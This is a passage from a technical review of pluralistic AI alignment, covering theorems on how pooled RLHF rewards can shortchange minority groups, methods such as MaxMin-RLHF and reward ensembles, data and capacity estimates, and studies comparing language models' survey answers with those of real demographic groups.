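Shirali and colleagues use richer data, in which every type of person labels each comparison, but they keep only the comparisons on which all types agree. If each type's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all types choose a, rather than all choosing b, are e raised to the sum of their score differences. The comparisons with agreement therefore reveal the average score difference, but the rest go unused. The researchers also prove that, with more than three types, any loss function that trains the language model directly and reliably finds the highest average reward must discard the disagreements. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards avoids discarding them.

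One experiment used Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and three simulated types of user who liked long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on pooled choices agreed with the true average across users on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous choices agreed on 93.9%. Ignoring the differences between users therefore lowered agreement by about four percentage points, which is far from the worst case.

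### Protecting the worst-off group

Average value isn't the only possible aim. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, are concerned with small groups whose preferences a single reward overrides. Their impossibility result begins with a lower bound on how far the pooled reward is from a group's own reward:

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / 4D

Here φ* is the parameters of the pooled reward, φ_u is the parameters of the reward fitted to group u alone, and η_u is the group's share of the data. D is an upper limit on the size of the features the reward model uses to compute its score. ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and with only two groups it is the total variation distance between their preferences. The theorem uses this result to derive a lower bound on the "alignment gap", the reward that group u loses, by its own standards, because developers trained the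 model on the pooled reward instead of the group's own. The bound is highest for small groups with unusual preferences.

The proof assumes a fixed set of groups and a reward that is a weighted sum of bounded features. It also compares the pooled model with one built for group u alone. When groups want different responses, any single model, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, will serve at least one group worse than a model built for that group would. So the theorem proves that some group loses out when groups that disagree share a model, but it doesn't prove that a pooled reward is the worst way to train that model.

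The proposed algorithm has two stages. In the first, it starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that annotator's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This requires knowing which choices came from the same person, so the limit on anonymous data still applies. In the second stage, the algorithm repeatedly finds the group of annotators with the lowest expected reward under the current language model and trains the language model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

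Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open assistant model, with two groups totaling 60 annotators. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and also judged the results. After four rounds, the algorithm had assigned every annotator to the correct group. The table gives results for one of three pairs of groups. Accuracy is how often a single reward model predicts a group's choices. The win rate is how often GPT-4, judging by that group's preferences, preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

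| Training data | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | Win rate, group 1 | Win rate, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, groups equal | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | | | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Once group 1 is twice as large as group 2, the single reward predicts group 2's choices no better than a coin flip, and at 10 to 1 it does worse. MaxMin-RLHF has the best result for group 2, with almost no loss for group 1. However, it seems to have had equal numbers of annotators from both groups, so it is fairer to compare it with the first row, where its advantage for group 2 is 8 points rather than 15. The test used only 50 prompts, and real annotators don't divide neatly into two groups.

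It is also hard to identify the worst-off group, because Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but it could make another group the worst off. Shirali and colleagues rule out max-min for this reason. They prove that only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives the same ranking under every set of rewards that fits the choices. Protecting the worst-off group is still a coherent aim, but it requires a common scale for the groups' rewards, which the choices alone can't provide.

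### How much welfare pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average welfare can be lost. In their model, each person values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter β that sets how consistently people choose the response they value more. The distortion of a training method is the largest possible ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get on average half the value they could have had.

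When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For Borda count, and so for idealised RLHF, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of this figure:

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
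| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more consistent, because consistent choices contain less information about how strongly people feel. The worst case resembles the Pell Grant story. A small minority values one response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority slightly prefers all the other responses. With the right group sizes, every comparison ends in a tie, and no method can identify the response the minority values.

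RLHF also penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, and with this penalty, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in β. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a case where most comparisons involve a response that the starting model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons well but ranks the two responses that the starting model is likely to write in the wrong order. It is an open question whether the distortion can be that large when the starting model itself generates the responses being compared, which is closer to common practice.

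A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without the restriction. It finds a mix of responses that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, without giving responses scores. In the example with A, B and C, it gives A every time because a majority prefers A to each rival. It mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the best mix gives each a third of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. The proof concerns preferences in general, and opinions that line up from left to right don't produce cycles. Without a cycle, the method can give 40% of people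 their last choice every time, so it is not a way to achieve distributional pluralism, even though it has the best guarantee for average welfare.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) presents a milder result about pooling. If people's values are weighted sums of known features, and the model gets the same questions in use as in training, then pooled RLHF has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as picking an annotator at random for each question and following their choice. Minorities' choices would then be followed in proportion to their numbers. This result applies to a model that picks each of two responses with the probability the fitted scores imply. But developers usually push a model towards the highest-scoring responses, which removes much of that proportionality.

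Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model responses. Under pooled RLHF, and also when they maximised average welfare, some people ended up worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random. They then required that nobody's welfare fall below a chosen floor. Average welfare dropped as they raised the floor, and a small number of people with unusual preferences accounted for the drop. In this dataset and three others, on kidney allocation, food donations and moral dilemmas, following the preferences of a randomly chosen person lost only a limited part of the highest possible average welfare, although in theory it can lose nearly all of it.

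### Scores that depend on who is asking

These theorems concern using one score, or one way of responding, for everybody. They can't show that a network is too small to hold many views, because most of them place no limit on the size of the model. The Borda result even lets each response's score be adjusted independently, which is more freedom than any real network has.

The problem in the example with A, B and C can be fixed with one extra input: which of the two groups a person belongs to. With this input, a reward model can learn both rankings exactly, and a language model can give A to the 60% and B to the 40%, so one network gives everybody their first choice. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an even simpler case. There are two equally common types of people and two responses, and each type values a different response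 at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mix of the responses has an average value of 1/2, while a model that is given the person's type achieves 1.

Groups overlap, but a person who is young, religious and rural can still receive only one response. Training separately for every combination of K traits could require 2^K models, each with little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep one mix of responses per group, blend the mixes of all the groups a person belongs to, and update them after each comparison. With enough data, the model achieves the best possible distortion guarantee for every group at once. The number of comparisons it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

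They tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, from which they simulated one comparison per person. The six groups were the whole sample and five groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning on the pooled comparisons. Choosing coffees at random scored 1.12, so pooled learning was worse than random choice for at least one group. Every method had to stay fairly close to a random choice, which probably kept the differences small.

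Knowing someone's group helps only if it predicts what they want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when it doesn't, the earlier lower bound on distortion applies in full. If all members of a group share a favourite response, the distortion for that group can approach 1, where 1 means no loss.

A reward model can represent some disagreement even without information about who is asking. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of possible scores. They used a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. The share of variation explained by the responses was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure shows that the model's scores reflected the conflict. The model can't recover every detail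 of the disagreement because the choices were anonymous.

Sometimes one response has to serve everyone, as when a model drafts a public notice or knows nothing about its user. The limits on pooling then apply in full, and the form of the reward model can cause a further failure. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank response b above response a even when every annotator prefers a. All the scores depend on the same few weights, so fitting the many other comparisons can outweigh fitting the unanimous one. This can't happen if each response has its own independent score, because a would have the higher Borda count.

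## How much capacity, data and computation a population would require

The theorems about pooled rewards mostly ignore network size, so we can't use them to work out how large a model would have to be to hold a population's views. A first estimate from simple arithmetic suggests that the answers take up little room, and that a shortage of people to ask would become a problem much sooner than a shortage of capacity.

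### Storing the answers

Suppose a model had to reproduce how 1,000 groups answer 10,000 survey questions, each with four possible answers. That makes ten million response distributions. The four shares in each distribution add up to one, so three numbers are enough to fix it. At two bytes per number, the whole table takes

10,000,000 × 3 × 2 bytes = 60 megabytes

Storing each number in one byte would halve the space required, and the rounding error would still be far smaller than the sampling error in a poll of a thousand people.

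A network stores information less directly than a table does. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates the capacity of models in the GPT family from experiments on hundreds of networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Networks given more random data memorised more, up to a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises this and related work as a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Sixty megabytes is 480 million bits, which would take about 130 million parameters at 3.6 bits each, or 240 million at 2 bits. That is 2–3% of a small model with 8 billion parameters.

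A model may not learn something in training even if it has the capacity to store it. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) treats a fully trained model as allocating its limited capacity to whatever reduces its prediction error most. When developers mix facts into a large amount of web text, the model learns those facts only once their share of the data, or the model's capacity, passes a threshold. The opinions of a small group might fall below such a threshold even though the model could easily store them. This is an inference from research on facts, and developers could avoid the problem by increasing the share of the group's answers in the training data.

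The estimate also assumes a fixed list of groups and questions. Storing a billion users' individual answers to the same 10,000 questions in a model, at two bits per answer, would take 2.5 terabytes, or about 5.6 trillion parameters. An ordinary database could hold those records, but it would not contain answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

### More combinations than respondents

The number of groups grows quickly as traits are combined. Twenty yes-or-no traits, such as being religious, owning a home or living in a city, make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Storing the distribution of answers to each of 10,000 questions for every combination would take about 63 gigabytes, or some 140 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each, which the largest models could hold.

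Ordinary surveys are too small to fill the table. A survey of 100,000 people, a hundred times the size of Gallup's abortion poll, would average about 0.1 respondents per combination. If all the combinations were equally common, 91% of them would have no respondents. Averaging 100 respondents per combination would take 105 million interviews, and for a combination with 100 respondents, the standard error on an evenly split yes-or-no question would still be five percentage points. With 33 traits, there are more combinations than people alive, so even interviewing everyone would leave some combinations empty.

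People's traits are correlated, so some combinations are common and many others occur in almost no one. This makes typical people easier to represent and unusual people harder.

### What people have in common

The usual way out is to assume that people who share a trait also share something in how they answer. For example, each trait might shift the log-odds of a "yes" by a fixed amount, whatever the person's other traits:

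log[P(yes) / P(no)] = b₀ + b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + … + b₂₀t₂₀

Here t is 1 for people who have the trait and 0 for everyone else. This formula has 21 numbers to estimate per question instead of 1,048,576, and all 100,000 respondents help estimate each one. If half of them have a trait, the estimated difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The formula then gives an answer for every combination of traits, including combinations that no respondent has.

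Whether that answer is right depends on the assumption. Suppose four groups of equal size have these levels of support for a policy:

| | Religious | Not religious |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 20% |
| Old | 20% | 80% |

Half of the young, half of the old, half of the religious and half of the non-religious support the policy, so the formula predicts 50% for everybody. It matches the national figure and all four single-trait figures exactly, but it is 30 points off for every group in the table.

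Adding a term for each of the 190 pairs of traits would correct this error, and a survey of 100,000 people can easily support that many terms. But adding a term for every possible set of traits brings back all 1,048,576 unknowns. The survey can therefore reveal exceptions that involve two or three common traits, but not one that is peculiar to a rare combination. So the assumption is most likely to fail unnoticed for small groups, because they have the fewest respondents.

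The same trade-off appears when people compare responses. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives a toy example in which every response has one true score. A reward model can then pool all the comparisons that involve a response, while an unrestricted model has to learn each pair separately. With 50 responses, the reward model estimates 49 score differences and the unrestricted model estimates 1,225 probabilities. The pooled estimates are more accurate for the same number of annotations, provided that such scores exist. They don't exist when majority preferences form a cycle.

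### A claimed impossibility

In *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (November 2025), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues argue that representing a global population is infeasible. Their "alignment trilemma" holds that no RLHF system can be representative, tractable and robust at once.

They write V_h(π) for the value that person h places on a policy π, which is a model's whole way of responding. A policy is ε-representative if

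|average of V_h(π) over the population − V̂(π)| ≤ ε

where V̂(π) is the estimate of that average from the learned reward model. A training procedure is tractable if the examples and computing steps it needs grow no faster than a polynomial in quantities such as the dimension of the problem and 1/ε. A policy is δ-robust if its average value stays above a chosen minimum with probability at least 1 − δ when somebody draws a perturbation at random from a set A. Perturbations include manipulated inputs, poisoned training data and changes in circumstances.

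According to the trilemma, representativeness and robustness together require a number of operations of at least the order of

κ × 2^d / (ε² n δ)

where d is the number of dimensions that describe the context. With 50 dimensions, 2^d is about 10¹⁵.

Sahoo and colleagues say they prove this bound, but their paper contains no proof. The introduction gives the formula without deriving it or defining κ. The closest they come to an argument is a short passage on an ideal policy, the one with the highest average value under the worst perturbation in A. They claim that finding this policy takes on the order of |A| × |H| / ε² samples, where |H| is the size of the population, and that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The two formulas seem inconsistent, because the second increases with the population while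 the first has n in the denominator, and the paper elsewhere uses n for the size of the population. The limitations section refers to "complexity sketches" that rely on worst-case reasoning, which seems a fair description.

The definition of representativeness is also much weaker than its name suggests, because it tests only whether developers know the average value people place on a policy, not whether the model reflects the variation around that average. If 90% of people value a policy at 1 and 10% value it at 0, the average is 0.9. A reward model that estimates 0.9 makes the policy perfectly representative, even though a tenth of the population gets nothing from it. A policy that everybody values at 0 would also be representative if the reward model estimated 0.

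Knowing the average is cheap. For values between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of m randomly chosen people misses the population's average by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). Setting this to 5% with ε = 0.01 gives

m = ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400

The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so the same number would be enough for a city or for the whole world. Sahoo and colleagues put the requirement for "true global representation" at 10 million to 100 million samples.

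The figure of 18,400 is for one fixed policy, whereas training searches through many. To estimate the averages of a million candidate policies, all to within 0.01, a developer would need about 87,500 people to judge every candidate. The number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Estimating an average this accurately for each of 1,000 separate groups takes more people, about 53,000 per group or 53 million in total. If the groups are all the combinations of a list of traits, the number of people needed grows exponentially with the number of traits, but it still doesn't depend on the size of the population.

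A tester can also check robustness, as the paper defines it, by sampling perturbations. A policy that fails under more than one perturbation in 1,000 has less than a 5% chance of passing 3,000 random draws. Each draw needs its own poll, so the test could require tens or hundreds of millions of judgments, but that number doesn't depend on how many perturbations are possible.

The bound becomes exponential when the argument replaces a random perturbation with the worst one. If 50 yes-or-no features describe a context, and nothing is known about how contexts resemble each other, a single bad context could be any one of about 10¹⁵, and ruling it out requires trying them all. This would be true even if everybody on Earth had identical values. So the bound, if it holds, measures what it takes to guarantee good behaviour everywhere, and has little to do with human diversity. That guarantee may be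 worth wanting where one rare failure could be catastrophic, but it seems an odd requirement for a model that represents opinions.

The paper doesn't establish that training a representative and robust policy is hard, though it may be, since finding a policy that passes a test can be much harder than running the test. One of the paper's suggestions for escaping the trilemma is to test 100 realistic scenarios instead of 2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts, which removes the exponential term.

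### A small panel of rewards

According to the same passage, adequate diversity requires a number of reward models at least proportional to the square root of the population, which is about 90,000 for eight billion people. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that, for one reasonable measure of diversity, the number needn't depend on the population's size.

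One approach replaces the single reward function with an ensemble, a set of reward functions whose weights add up to one. For any two responses to a prompt, let p* be the share of annotators who prefer the first, and p̂ the total weight of the reward functions that score the first higher. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average of (p̂ − p*)², over prompts and pairs of responses, is at most ε.

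The proof uses k annotators picked at random, as in an opinion poll, and gives each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. On any pair, the expected squared error of p̂ is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one panel must do as well as the average, so a panel of 1/(4ε) rewards is always enough.

Because ε is a squared error, halving the typical error requires four times as many rewards in the panel. A typical error of ten percentage points requires 25 rewards, five points requires 100, and one point requires 2,500. Because ε is also an average over pairs, it can be low even when the panel leaves out a small group. A random panel of 25 has a 60% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

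The theorem shows that a good panel exists but gives no method for finding one. Nobody can observe an annotator's complete reward function. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when the exact split on every pair is known. They therefore use a heuristic that trains one reward model, trains the next on the remaining error, and then readjusts the weights.

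They tested this on four datasets with up to eight reward models, all built on Llama 3 8B. On new prompts, two to four rewards were often enough to beat the best possible score for a single reward that always sides with the majority, and the gains tapered off at around six. That baseline is easy to beat because it treats every majority as unanimous. If 70% of annotators prefer a response, it predicts 100%, which gives a squared error of 0.09. A Bradley–Terry reward can predict 70%, so the experiment doesn't rule out that one such reward would do as well as several on individual pairs.

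In theory, much more data is needed than the experiments suggest. For eight rewards that each weigh 4,096 features (the width of Llama 3 8B's internal representation), the paper's guarantee is uninformative until there are tens of millions of comparisons, whereas the largest dataset had 263,256.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can drop rewards that disagree unusually often with the population, and that the resulting loss of calibration is limited. The rule is meant to exclude extreme views, but it can also exclude a minority's views. Suppose 10% of people disagree with the other 90% about every pair. A reward that matches the minority's views disagrees with a random person 90% of the time, compared with 10% for the majority's reward. If the cutoff is eight times the lowest possible rate of disagreement, or 80%, developers would drop the minority's reward.

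An ensemble that matches a population's preferences between every pair of responses may still not match its preferences among three or more. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50 and nobody's favourite is B. If the population is instead split equally among all six possible rankings, every pair still splits 50–50, but B is the favourite of a third of people. An ensemble trained on pairs can't distinguish these populations. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking people to rank longer lists.

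### Describing a person with a few numbers

A panel represents the population without saying which view belongs to whom. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, instead give each person h a reward of their own, made from shared parts:

r_h(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_dφ_d(x, y)

A network learns the features φ from all the raters' choices, and only the weights w differ from person to person. With 32 features and two bytes per weight, one person's weights take up 64 bytes and a billion people's take up 64 gigabytes, compared with 2.5 terabytes for the table of individual answers. The weights also apply to prompts that nobody has rated. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on a closely related design, in which a new annotator's weights can be fitted from very few comparisons.

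Barreto and colleagues tested the idea on artificial users. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each property, which makes 8,192 possible users. The model, Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B, learned its own features from choices between about 61,000 pairs of responses. Given ten choices by a new user, it correctly predicted that user's other choices about 70% of the time. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each user did not improve its predictions, so features learned without distinguishing between users seem to have missed the differences in their preferences. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the same ten choices in their prompts, did about as well as chance.

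The artificial users suited the method because 13 numbers describe each of them completely. The experiment shows that the method can find a simple structure where one exists, but not whether real people's values have such a structure. In a second test, eight or ten existing reward models replaced the users, and the method matched or beat the simpler baselines in most cases. But each of those models already averages over many people. If someone cares about something that none of the features captures, more answers from that person won't help.

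The paper also gives a bound on how much data is needed. Suppose m raters give n answers each. For a fixed predictor of people's choices, the gap between its average error on these data and its average error in the whole population is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

W is how much the error varies among one person's answers, and B is how much the average error varies between people. Only W is divided by n, so more answers from the same people do not reduce the B term.

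Suppose W and B are both 0.05, on a scale where errors run from 0 to 1. At 95% confidence, 10,000 people with one answer each give a bound of about 0.009. A hundred people with 100 answers each give 0.075, and unlimited answers from the same hundred people would only lower it to 0.074. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is smallest when every answer comes from a different person.

That advice is sound for checking how well a predictor works across a population, but not for every purpose. One choice isn't enough to determine a person's 32 weights. If each person makes only one choice, the results can't always show which of two models people value more on average, however many people take part. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many repeated answers would be enough if people's values had nothing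 in common.

Let p be the chance that a given person picks A over B on a given task. With d answers from each person, the data determine only the population averages of p, p², ..., p^d. The difference in value between A and B for that person is proportional to log(p/(1 − p)), which isn't a polynomial in p, so two populations can have the same d averages even though one values A more on average and the other values B more. However, polynomials of degree d approximate this function over the relevant range with an error that shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of answers needed from each person therefore grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the ranking must detect. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate.

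With values between 0 and 1 and moderately noisy choices (β = 1), the upper limit on the bias falls from 0.022 with 10 repeated answers per person to 0.0005 with 20. One algorithm decides at random how many answers to use from each person. In simulations it used between 1 and 2.24 on average, though it occasionally needs many more. The number of people required grows roughly with 1/Δ², as in ordinary polling. LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses, collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 dataset, an average of fewer than three each. The harder assumption to meet is that each repeated answer contains independent noise.

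### The cost of reaching agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, takes a different route to the conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable. In this model, N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree about M objectives. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents begin with different beliefs and private information, and they exchange messages until, with high probability, any two of them expect nearly the same value for each objective, to within ε. Nayebi proves that in some cases this takes a number of bits of at least the order of

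M × N² × log(1/ε)

even if the agents reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

Leaving out the unknown constant factor, this requirement comes to about 83 megabytes for 100 objectives, 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01. It grows exponentially only if the number of objectives does, for example if every state of the world needs its own objective. This is the same problem as with the table of trait combinations when its cells share nothing.

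The N² factor may also be too high. The proof appears in an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025). It uses an example based on a sum of the agents' private numbers and adds up the communication needed for every pair of agents. But the agents in this model broadcast their messages. Each could announce a number once and the others could do the addition, so the communication needed would seem to grow with N rather than N².

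For agents with limited computing power, Nayebi derives running times that are exponential in the number of states. In one example with only two agents and one objective, the number of steps has more than ten trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one procedure, so it doesn't show that agents would need anywhere near that many steps. There is also an exponential lower limit, but it applies to procedures that rely on random sampling, in a case where the agents disagree about an extremely rare state. As with the trilemma, the long running time comes from searching for something rare among a very large number of possibilities.

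Nayebi's criterion is met when everybody's expectations have converged, but a model of a divided population should report that they haven't. Recording where each of 1,000 people stands on 100 objectives, to the same precision, takes about 83 kilobytes and doesn't require them to talk to each other. The theorem is more relevant when everybody has to live with a single rule, such as one for when a model should refuse a request. In that case, Nayebi's advice to settle on a small number of objectives makes sense.

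## How models' answers compare with those of real groups

A model with ample capacity to represent a population's answers may still not produce them. Researchers have tested this in two main ways. Some ask a model survey questions without telling it whom to speak for, and see which groups its answers resemble. Others use persona prompting and compare each persona's answers with those of the matching group.

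### Whose opinions a model gives by default

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was the first large audit of the answers models give by default. Its benchmark, OpinionQA, has 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American surveys, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The researchers used Wasserstein distance to compare nine models' first-token probabilities with people's answers. The gap between the models and the American public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, while models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and well-off people. Naming a group in the prompt brought the models' answers only a little closer to that group's.

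In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared a model's answers with those of people in different countries. Their benchmark, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. By default, the Anthropic model they tested answered most like people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When they asked it to answer as someone from another country, its answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably bring the answers closer to those of its speakers.

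Later work cast doubt on what such rankings mean. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 39 models questions from a large census survey. The models' answers depended largely on the order and labels of the options, and correcting for this removed the differences between models. Simple software could distinguish the models' answers from real census answers almost perfectly. Models seemed to resemble a group more when its answers were more evenly spread. For example, a model with no opinion that answers a yes-or-no question at random exactly matches a group that splits evenly, but is off by 30 points for a group that splits 80 to 20.

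A model's default answers can't match two groups whose answers differ. Gallup's abortion figures for Republicans and Democrats are 0.48 apart in total variation distance. By the triangle inequality, a model's distances from the two parties must add up to at least 0.48, so it must be at least 0.24 away from one of them. Persona prompting removes this limit because the prompt names a group and the model can answer differently for each one. Default answers only show how a model responds when nobody names a group, so a poor default score is not evidence that the model lacks information about a group.

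### Silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) made the optimistic case for personas in *Out of One, Many*. They turned the traits of respondents to American election surveys into short backstories and had GPT-3 answer as each person. They called the result a silicon sample. According to *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of this research, the simulated presidential votes correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94 across three elections. The links between different answers also looked realistic. Cramér's V, which measures the association between two traits from 0 to 1, differed by an average of 0.026 between the simulated and real data. But the backstories included party and ideology, which largely determine how Americans vote.

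In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to adopt personas with demographic and political traits and rate how warmly each felt towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those of a real survey, but the simulated people differed from one another less than real people do, a pattern known as variance compression. The links between people's traits and their answers were also often wrong. Small changes in wording shifted the results, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over a three-month period.

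Later evidence suggests that the early success was real but narrow. For *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the polling firm Verasight built the strongest simulation it could. The simulation recovered the broad partisan pattern on a few prominent political questions, but failed on almost everything else and in the breakdowns by group. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts for 14 races. The simulated surveys had a root mean square error of 8.3 points on the margin between the two main parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages on the same day. Verasight sells access to human respondents, so it has an interest in this result, but anyone can check the forecasts against the vote.

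*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared answers from 18 models with those in a large American election study. Performance varied widely between models and was weak for subgroups, though advocates of simulated respondents often present subgroup analysis as a strength of the method.

Results outside the United States are just as uneven. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) compared 189,696 simulated respondents with a Chilean survey. Accuracy on questions about trust exceeded 90%, but it varied considerably between questions, and the match was best for people aged 45–59. If 90% of people distrust an institution, a model that always answers "distrust" is 90% accurate even though it doesn't distinguish between individuals.

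### Less accurate than the survey average

A model's answers are informative about a group only if they improve on a very simple guess, such as the average answer of everyone surveyed. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) compared answers from three leading models, prompted with personas, with the results of ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values, and the groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group.

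A model can capture some real differences between groups and still fail this test. In Gallup's abortion poll, 23% of men, 40% of women and 33% of all adults chose "legal under any circumstances". Using 33% for both sexes gives an error of 10 points for men and 7 for women, or 8.5 on average. A model that estimates 15% for men and 50% for women correctly puts women higher but exaggerates the gap, and its average error is 9 points. A model that estimates 40% for men and 57% for women gets the gap exactly right, but both figures are 17 points too high.

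On average, a researcher who has a survey's overall figures would do better to assume that groups don't differ than to rely on simulated respondents. This comparison somewhat favors the overall figures, because they aren't known until the survey has been run. The result is still serious for anyone who buys simulated respondents to learn how groups differ.

Accuracy was also lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Sampling noise may explain part of this for small minorities, but it is less likely to explain it for people with less education or lower incomes, because they are numerous.

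Depending on the topic, the models shrank or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely got right which groups differ most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in opposite ways on the same question. On some questions about access to services and other lived experience, the models erased differences that the surveys had found, while they exaggerated others by education, sex and race or ethnicity. Because the errors vary with the topic and the model, no single correction factor would fix them. Ratto warns that using such simulations to design policy or to counsel people on health and jobs could cause significant harm.

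### Differences between countries

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, propose a way to measure whether a simulation shrinks or enlarges differences. For each question, they average the countries' response distributions, giving every country equal weight. They then take the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country's distribution and this average, and average the results over countries and questions:

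CD = average over questions and countries of JS(country's distribution, average distribution)

Dividing the divergence between countries in the simulated answers by the divergence in the human answers gives the percentage that the model preserves. Chae and colleagues call a result below 100% flattening, because the simulated countries are too similar, and a result above 100% caricature, because they are too different.

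Suppose 70% of people in country A and 30% in country B agree with a statement. The average is 50%, and each country's divergence from it is 0.030. The table compares three possible models:

| | Agree in A | Agree in B | Error per country | Divergence preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 30% | | 100% |
| Model 1 | 60% | 40% | 10 points | 24% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 20% | 10 points | 241% |
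| Model 3 | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 100% |

Models 1 and 2 are equally far from the human answers, but one understates the difference between the countries and the other exaggerates it. The percentages look extreme because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference, so halving the gap between the countries leaves about a quarter of the divergence. Model 3 gets a perfect score even though it gives each country the other's answers. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't detect this, and they don't offer it as a general score for quality.

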